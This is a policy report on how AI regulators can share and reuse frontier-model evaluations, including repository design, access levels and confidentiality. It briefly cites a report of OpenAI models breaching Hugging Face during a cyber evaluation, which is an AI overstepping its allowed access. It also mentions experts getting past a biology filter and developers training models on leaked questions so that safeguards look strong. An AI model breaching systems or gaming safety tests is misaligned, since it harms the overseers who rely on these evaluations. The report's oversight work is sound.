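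The law also directs the agency to avoid duplication by accepting existing audits and reports that meet its requirements. This applies only to the section on designating auditors, so it may save an auditor from proving its competence twice, but it doesn't exempt a developer from SB 53.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The two laws could eventually give other overseers a list of auditors whose qualifications somebody has already checked, as the medical device programme does. But Illinois's audit requirement starts on the same day as California's deadline for its designation criteria, so developers will probably have to choose auditors for the first Illinois audits before California has designated many.

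### A checklist for relying on an AI evaluation

An overseer that wants to rely on another's evaluation should compare six things with what it needs:

| Item | When the overseer can rely on the result | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The tested build is the one in question | Find out what changed and retest what the change could affect |
| Risk | The test measured the same skill or behaviour | Use it only as background |
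| Elicitation | Tools, attempts and reasoning time match or exceed what users could apply | Treat a low score as a possible underestimate |
| Depth of access | The tester could see enough to support the conclusion | Ask for a further test with deeper access |
| Independence | The developer did not control the method or the report | Check the raw results, or choose another evaluator |
| Date | Nothing relevant has changed since the test | Set an expiry date or repeat the test |

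Two published scales make some of these comparisons easier. Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels for tests of dangerous capabilities:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers, and minimal technical information | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internal data, and substantial information | A model with a significant jump in capability |
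| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, including the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

An overseer who knows the access level still has to ask which version of the model the evaluator tested, because an evaluator with AL1 access might have a version without safeguards or only the public one. The researchers think their levels correspond to three descriptions of appropriate access in the EU code, with AL1 as "best practice" and AL2 as "the state of the art". Two evaluators could therefore both claim to have had appropriate access even if one saw much more than the other.

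*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a whole company, which describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more private information and examine the company more broadly. At AAL-4, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

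An overseer needs both scales because a test can rate high on one and low on the other. For example, an evaluator might have AL3 access to a model's internals but have to take the developer's word that this was the model it planned to release.

Independence is harder to score. The AI Office is developing a system to score external evaluators on qualifications and independence, and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

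Personal ties can matter too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. In such a small field, an overseer that rejected everyone with a personal connection might have no evaluators left. It should ask evaluators to disclose these ties and have someone without them check the most important findings.

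The overseer can also check a sample of the results. Suppose AISI has saved the transcripts of 100 tasks, and the AI Office regrades 20 chosen at random. If AISI graded ten of the 100 wrongly, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If AISI graded only two wrongly, the chance is about 36%. Regrading a sample can reveal careless work with little effort, but it won't reveal that the tasks were too easy or that AISI gave the model poor tools.

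### A March evaluation after a June update

Suppose AISI tests build 7 of a model from 8 to 26 March 2027 and, with the developer's permission, gives the AI Office its full report. On 14 June, the developer releases build 9, after training the model further on coding, allowing it to reason for longer, and replacing the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. In July, the AI Office wants to know how much of AISI's work it can still use.

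| March finding | What changed in June | What the AI Office does |
|---|---|---|
| The model completed 41 of 100 network intrusion tasks | Coding training and reasoning time | Runs the same tasks again |
| It answered 120 of 200 biology questions correctly | Reasoning time | Repeats a random 50 questions |
| Experts got past the biology filter in nine hours | The filter | Runs a new test |
| The developer's controls on its weights were adequate | Nothing, according to the developer | Checks records of changes since March |

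The cyber score is now useful only as a baseline, but the AI Office can reuse AISI's tasks and scoring method instead of designing a test. The filter result is obsolete because the developer no longer uses that filter.

Of the 50 repeated biology questions, build 7 answered 30 correctly and build 9 answered 31. Build 9 got five right that build 7 got wrong, and four wrong that build 7 got right. Under the rough rule from the college example, chance is an unlikely explanation only if those two numbers differ by more than 2 × √9, or 6, and they differ by one. But six questions out of 50 is 12 percentage points, so a real improvement of nearly that size could go unnoticed.

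That may be acceptable if the developer's threshold for concern is 80%, because the March score was 60%. If the threshold is 70%, the AI Office should repeat all 200 questions. If answers changed at the same rate, about 36 would differ between the builds, and the office could detect a change of about 6 points.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a full set of new tests would take 400 staff hours: 160 for cyber skills, 120 for biology, 80 for the filter and 40 for security. The AI Office might instead spend 110 hours on cyber skills, 30 on biology, 80 on the filter and 10 on security. Adding 20 hours to work through the checklist would bring the total to 250, a saving of 150 hours. Real savings are also likely to be partial, because an update rarely leaves everything else unchanged.

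The AI Office also has to verify the developer's description of the update, and can request the training records to do so. If the developer also trained build 9 on biology papers without disclosing it, a sample of 50 questions would be a poor substitute for a new test. The AI Office should also be sceptical if the developer calls the update minor and offers only AL1 access. If build 9 completes 63 of the intrusion tasks, the update was not minor, and AL2 access would be more appropriate.

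Much of this would be easier if AISI had specified in March what would make its findings lapse. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. AISI could have written that its cyber score would lapse after any further coding training, and its filter result after any change to the filter. The developer could then have told every overseer in June which findings had lapsed.

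### Embedded evaluators as a common source

Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's, could notice such changes as they happen. Those at Anthropic and OpenAI stayed for days or weeks, and each team worked on a single investigation. Evaluators who stayed longer could supply evidence to several overseers at once.

If six overseers each send two people to a developer for three weeks, 12 outsiders get access to sensitive systems and do 36 person-weeks of work. A team of three does the same amount of work in 12 weeks. The developer explains its systems once, and the team can answer an overseer's later questions without starting again.

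The AI Office plans to hold an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals on how to run these evaluations, including what qualifications the evaluators should have, who should grade them, how much access they need and how long they should stay. It also seeks proposals on how to settle disputes about widening an assessment and when a developer may redact or delay a report.

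Participants could raise the question of how one team could serve several overseers, which the call doesn't specifically cover. The contract would need to name every overseer entitled to the findings and let each add questions. The team should send them all the same account of what it examined and what the developer refused to show it. An overseer outside the EU may need a separate agreement to receive confidential material.

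The overseers should choose the team together, because a team chosen by the developer might favor the developer, and all the overseers would be relying on its findings. If an American team works for European overseers, the contract should require the team to tell them about any government order that limits what it can share.

Evaluators who work beside a developer's engineers for a year may start to share their assumptions. The Commission's call suggests rotating individual evaluators and requiring a gap between jobs. If one member of a team of three were replaced every four months, nobody would stay longer than a year, and two people who knew the company would always remain. The overseers should still send a different team to test any model near a dangerous threshold.

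## Building a shared evaluation repository

The AI Office can reuse AISI's March tests only if it knows they exist. Its staff could look them up in a shared evaluation repository, a store of evaluation records that several overseers can read and add to. They can't rely on the developer's evidence file for this, because the developer controls it and decides what to send.

### What a record has to hold

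An official who finds a score in the repository will still send the developer a request if the record leaves obvious questions unanswered. The table shows a complete record for a hypothetical AISI cyber test in March 2027, with the question that each entry answers. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

| Field | Sample entry | Question it saves |
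|---|---|---|
| Record | No. 183, opened 8 March 2027, closed 26 March | How old is this? |
| Model version | Build 7, with its fingerprint; safeguards off | Is this the model we mean? |
| Access | Answers only, through the developer's API | How much could the tester see? |
| Test | Network intrusion set, version 2.3; 100 unpublished tasks, each with a fingerprint | Is this the test we would run? |
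| Test software | Inspect, with the exact release | Could the software explain the score? |
| Elicitation | Code editor and terminal, one attempt per task, two-hour limit, no extra training | Could users get more out of the model? |
| Result | 41 of 100 tasks; likely range 31 to 51; higher means more capable | How precise is the score? |
| Scoring | Automatic, with 20 transcripts checked by a person | Who decided what counted as success? |
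| Raw outputs | 100 transcripts on AISI's server, with fingerprints and a contact | Can we check it ourselves? |
| Who ran it | AISI's cyber team, which chose the tasks | Did the developer shape the test? |
| Who paid | UK government; the developer gave free use of the model | Did anyone have a stake in the result? |
| Other tests of this build | Six started, five reported; one abandoned on 10 March when a server failed, after 7 successes in 15 tasks | Did anyone leave out a worse result? |
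| Disagreement | One tester expects more than 50 with ten attempts | Did the team agree? |
| Lapses | After more coding training or longer reasoning time | Can we still use it? |

The likely range is the score plus or minus twice √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points. This range accounts for chance in which tasks the set included, but not for poor elicitation, which could leave the score far below the true figure.

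The entries on payment, access and disagreement follow an open letter that more than 100 researchers and others signed in September 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators who work inside a developer to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. It also asks them to disclose their access and the terms of the evaluation, and asks companies to let them share how their conclusions differ.

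The entry for other tests is the hardest to keep accurate. The tester should open the record on the day a test starts, as with a developer's test log. If the tester abandons a test, its record stays in the repository and is marked as abandoned.

### Every Eval Ever

The closest working example is a public repository for researchers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a common format for evaluation results and a collection on Hugging Face to which anyone can submit them. By early May, the collection held more than 200,000 results, originally in 31 different formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks (standard tests).

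Each record covers one run of an evaluation and has up to five parts:

- **Source.** Who produced the result, whether it came from a document or directly from a test, and whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party or the person submitting the record.
- **Model.** Its name, and the online service or local software that ran it.
- **Settings.** For example, the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are.
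- **Results.** The score, its uncertainty and whether a lower number is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language if lower is better, but poor on a coding test.
- **Individual answers.** An optional second file with each prompt, output and score, including the tools an agent used.

The researchers collected detailed comments from about 40 people and less detailed ones from about 110 more. They made few fields required, because a strict format would have excluded most existing results. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the record shows it as missing rather than as a default value.

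The project has converters that translate the logs of three widely used testing programs into the common format, so nobody has to retype old results. The converter for Inspect, AISI's own framework, keeps the prompt template, the tools, the limits on each task and the identity of any model that graded the answers. AISI could therefore fill in much of the sample record automatically.

Software then checks that each submission has the required fields and files and uses the correct data types, and it flags likely duplicates. A maintainer reviews each submission before it enters the collection. These checks can show that a record is incomplete, but not whether its contents are true.

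The collection is large, but about 98% of its results don't identify the service that ran the model. That figure is so high partly because one website about research papers, alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the results. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, still only 27% of records name the service and 23% give the temperature. If a repository for overseers made these fields optional, it would probably fill up with records nobody could rely on.

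#### Different scores from the same test

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an account by one of the organisations behind the project, reports that scores on supposedly identical tests can differ by up to 20 percentage points. In the best-known case, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, under one testing program and 48.8% under another. If a safety test had a threshold of 60%, a gap of that size could determine whether a developer had to strengthen its safeguards.

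The software around an agent can matter even more. Batzner and colleagues' records include results on a test of whether agents can reproduce the findings of published research:

| Agent software | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Two overseers could report their scores accurately and still disagree, because one that used Claude Code would conclude that the newer model was far more capable, and one that used CORE-Agent would conclude that it was less capable.

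The researchers also reran 14 tests on three models and compared each answer's score with the official record. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three all involved one test, whose official and new versions used the same 1,000 identification numbers but had no questions in common. A newer version of a common data-handling program had put the source data in a different order, so the same instructions picked different questions. This is why the sample record has a fingerprint for each task as well as a version number for the test.

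In another test, one model's official score was zero because every recorded answer was blank. The model had begun each answer with a new line, which the testing software treated as a signal to stop. In the rerun, the model scored low but above zero. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the same fault could make a capable model look harmless, and only someone with the raw outputs would notice.

Some disagreement between official and new scores is due to chance. On a test of factual knowledge with random sampling, they agreed about 92% of the time. If a model has probability *p* of getting a question right, two independent runs agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is about 92% when *p* is 4% but only 50% when *p* is 50%. An overseer that treated every mismatch as an error would waste a lot of the developer's time.

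#### Why overseers can't use it unchanged

Anyone can read Every Eval Ever. That suits research, but a public transcript of an expert getting past a biology filter would help others do the same. The project also never deletes an accepted record, so a dangerous transcript uploaded by mistake would stay public. Overseers need to be able to remove a transcript's contents while keeping a record of what they removed and why.

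The format has no main field for who paid, whether the safeguards were on, or which other tests the evaluator started. Contributors could put these facts in a general notes field or leave them out. Coverage is weakest for some harder cases, such as tests with several agents or with human judges.

Overseers could keep most of the format and the converters, require more fields, and run the repository on their own machines. They would also save money by reusing results, though it is hard to estimate how much. Batzner and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reproduce their collection would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on the model's price. Their estimate excludes agents, repeated runs and human labour, which are a large part of the cost of a serious safety test.

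### Clearinghouses, registries and testing once

Several proposals resemble a shared repository but would serve a different purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, help fund them through an opt-in industry fee, and assign them to developers. Its four recommendations concern who does the audits, not where the results go. Such a body could still support a repository. Because it assigns the auditors, it would know which audits should exist, so it could require a record of each one and notice when a record was missing.

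Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, came closer to a shared result. In February 2025 it announced an agreement with the US institute that is now CAISI. Under it, a developer could test its model once with Scale and share the results with a network of government institutes "if desired".

The last two words leave room for selective disclosure. The developer should have to name the recipients before the test starts, and the repository should record that the test took place even if the developer later changes its mind.

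The partnership published its first benchmark in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, while the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it. DualChem gives governments a common test, but they still need somewhere to store the results.

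Earlier proposals were mainly about warnings. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) suggested a clearinghouse through which developers, US agencies and other companies would tell each other early about capabilities that could cause or prevent harm. A related memo, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* (Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee), recommended that Congress give this job to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that later proposed quarterly reports from developers. BIS would have received reports of these capabilities, sorted them by urgency and passed them on to give defenders as much time as possible to prepare.

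A repository has to hold unremarkable results as well as alarming ones. A warning system carries only alarming results, so when it has no warning about a model, an official can't tell whether the model passed its tests or nobody ran them.

Overseers could compare the repository with a model registry, which lists the models that exist and who is responsible for them, to find models that have no test results. The BIS reports would have produced something like a registry. Parts of one already exist because providers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk. Illinois will also require disclosure statements from large developers in January 2027.

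### Choices in designing the store

#### One central store or several linked ones

A central store is easier to search, and it keeps working if a member leaves. One team can look after its security. It also needs fewer agreements. Six overseers would need 15 agreements to cover every pair, but each would sign only one to join a central store.

Linked stores suit overseers in different countries better than a single central store. Each overseer keeps its own files under its own law, and a shared index lists what the others hold. A thief who broke into one store would not get everything. The members can still avoid 15 separate agreements by all signing the same one.

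A central index that links to files each member keeps is probably the better choice for AI overseers. The index would hold the main facts of each test, including fingerprints of the transcripts, so a member couldn't change its files later without others being able to detect it. The main drawback is that a government could cut off access to its files during a dispute, as the United States temporarily did with AISI's access to models. Members should therefore agree to leave at least the result and settings in the index if they withdraw.

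#### Who may read what

The EU's AI Act already gives different readers different amounts of detail. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe how sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality, while the public gets a summary. A repository could have three tiers:

| Tier | What it holds | Who reads it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Model, subject of the test, tester and date, once the developer has released the model | Anyone | Outsiders can see which tests exist and ask about gaps |
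| Member | Results, settings, who paid, disagreements | Every overseer in the group | Most follow-up requests concern these facts |
| Restricted | Transcripts, test questions, ways past safeguards | Named staff with a reason | These could help an attacker or a rival |

More tiers would fit the evidence more closely but would cause more arguments about where each file belongs. Testers also have an incentive to restrict results that embarrass them. The group could put every result in the member tier by default and require a written reason for moving it to the restricted tier.

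#### Who may add and correct records

It makes sense to let developers add records to the repository as long as each record shows who ran the test, as records in Every Eval Ever do. Developers run most of the tests, so a repository without their results would prevent few overlapping requests. The advantage of accepting records only from overseers is that readers could be confident that no developer chose the contents.

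A shared repository needs strict rules for corrections. Every Eval Ever proposes a procedure in which nobody edits an accepted record. Instead, the contributor adds a corrected one, and the two records link to each other. A retracted record stays visible, with the reason for its retraction. If two parties dispute a result, maintainers attach a note and keep both versions, without ruling on which is right. Nobody had disputed a contribution when the paper appeared, so the procedure is untested.

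Overseers could adopt most of this. Only the tester would issue corrections, but the developer and other overseers could attach replies. A developer could then point out a mistake without being able to rewrite an unwelcome finding. Some overseers have to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell, so they couldn't always leave a dispute open. The person using the record would have to settle the point or order a new test.

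#### How long records stay valid

A fixed expiry period, such as six months, is simple to apply and works even when nobody reports a change to the model. Conditions written by the tester, such as the one in the sample record, are more accurate, because a model can change a week after a test or not at all for a year. The store could use both, so that a result lapses when a condition fails or the six months run out, whichever comes first. A lapsed record should stay in the store as a baseline for later tests.

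### Confidentiality and security

Article 78 of the AI Act limits what the AI Office could contribute to the repository. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets and source code that they obtain (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). The exception for regulators outside the EU applies only "where necessary" (*Article 78 confidentiality*).

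A critic writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2025) thinks the article favours companies. A company can often block disclosure just by claiming secrecy, while an authority must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary". The easiest remedy is to get the developer's consent to share results before testing begins. The access agreement could name the overseers that will receive the results and require the developer to give a specific reason for each passage it wants to withhold. The developer could also file a copy directly in the repository, so the AI Office would not have to pass it on.

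**Public records requests.** Many public bodies must release documents on request, with exceptions that vary between governments. A rival company could send its request to the member with the weakest exceptions. Members can reduce this risk by reading restricted files on the owner's system without keeping copies, and by agreeing to consult the owner before releasing anything. Lawyers should check beforehand whether access alone makes a file subject to a member's disclosure law.

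Too much secrecy is also a problem. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the undisclosed American framework for testing frontier models. Protect Democracy, which sued, soon received 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of substance was blacked out. A public tier of the repository would at least show that tests had taken place, even while a court decided what else to release.

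**Classified results.** The European Commission's *Recital 167* includes classified information in what everyone applying the Act should protect, and the NSA's cyber benchmarks are classified anyway. If the NSA agrees, the index can still hold a placeholder with the build, the date and a contact with clearance. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants as outside assessors could write an unclassified version of the results. If even the existence of a test is secret, the other members will have to run their own.

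An attacker who stole a full set of transcripts would learn how to get past the safeguards of every major developer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) describes a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts Every Eval Ever. Nextgov reported in June 2026 that hackers had also breached a US Department of Homeland Security network for sharing information. The strongest protection is to keep less data in the repository. Transcripts can stay with the tester, and the index can omit any detail that would help an attacker. The repository should also record who opens each file and alert the owner if someone opens an unusual number.

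### Leaked questions and shared mistakes

If test questions reach a model's training data, the model's score no longer measures what it can do. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of 100 tasks without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 20 of them. It will solve those 20 and about 32 of the other 80, for a score of 52%. On a capability test, the inflated score could cause a false alarm. A leak from a test of safeguards is worse, because a developer could train its model to refuse those exact questions and make weak safeguards look strong.

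Governments already try to keep test questions from leaking. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models on exclusive data. Scale also keeps DualChem's questions away from the models being tested. A repository can hold fingerprints of the questions and a few examples instead of the full set. If a member needs the full set, its copy could contain a unique string of random characters. If a model could later complete that string, testers would know which copy had leaked. Testers should also keep some questions out of the repository.

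Mistakes spread through a shared repository just as easily. If the record with the blank answers had come from a safety test, every overseer that relied on it could have concluded the model was harmless. Each record should list the decisions that depend on it, so the owner can warn the overseers who made them when it issues a correction. Someone should rerun a random sample of tests every year. A model near a dangerous threshold still needs at least two records from teams that use different methods.

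### Why overseers might not contribute

Writing a good record takes time, and most of the benefit goes to others. An institute may also worry that another team will find a flaw in its work, or that developers will be less open if they know a regulator will read everything. CAISSI has stopped publishing its evaluations, so it may not want to put them in a shared repository.

Suppose three overseers each run four tests of a model. Writing a record of one test takes five hours and saves each overseer that reads it 30 hours. An overseer that contributes its four records spends 20 hours writing them and saves 240 hours if the other two also contribute. But if it can read their records without contributing, it saves the same 240 hours without spending the 20. If all three withhold their records for this reason, the repository stays empty and none of them saves any time.

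Reciprocal access removes the temptation to hold back tests. An overseer can read the member tier only if it has entered every test it ran in the past year that it may legally share, so it must contribute to get the net saving of 220 hours. The rule should cover all tests rather than a set number, because an overseer could otherwise enter only its least interesting ones.

When two overseers deliberately run the same test, the repository can keep both records sealed until both teams have filed, so that neither team can adjust its conclusions to match the other's.

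A strict rule would shut out members with little to contribute. California's officials don't test models, and a small institute may run only one test a year. Such members could earn access in other ways, such as translating questions, checking grades or, where the law allows, sharing incident reports. Every member should receive warnings of urgent danger, whatever it has contributed.

Reciprocity is a weaker incentive for an overseer that doesn't need the others' results. The NSA has its own benchmarks and far more money than any civilian institute, so access to AISI's records may not persuade it to share. AISI would probably give most members more than it received from them, but it might still join to get the results that the AI Office can demand by law.
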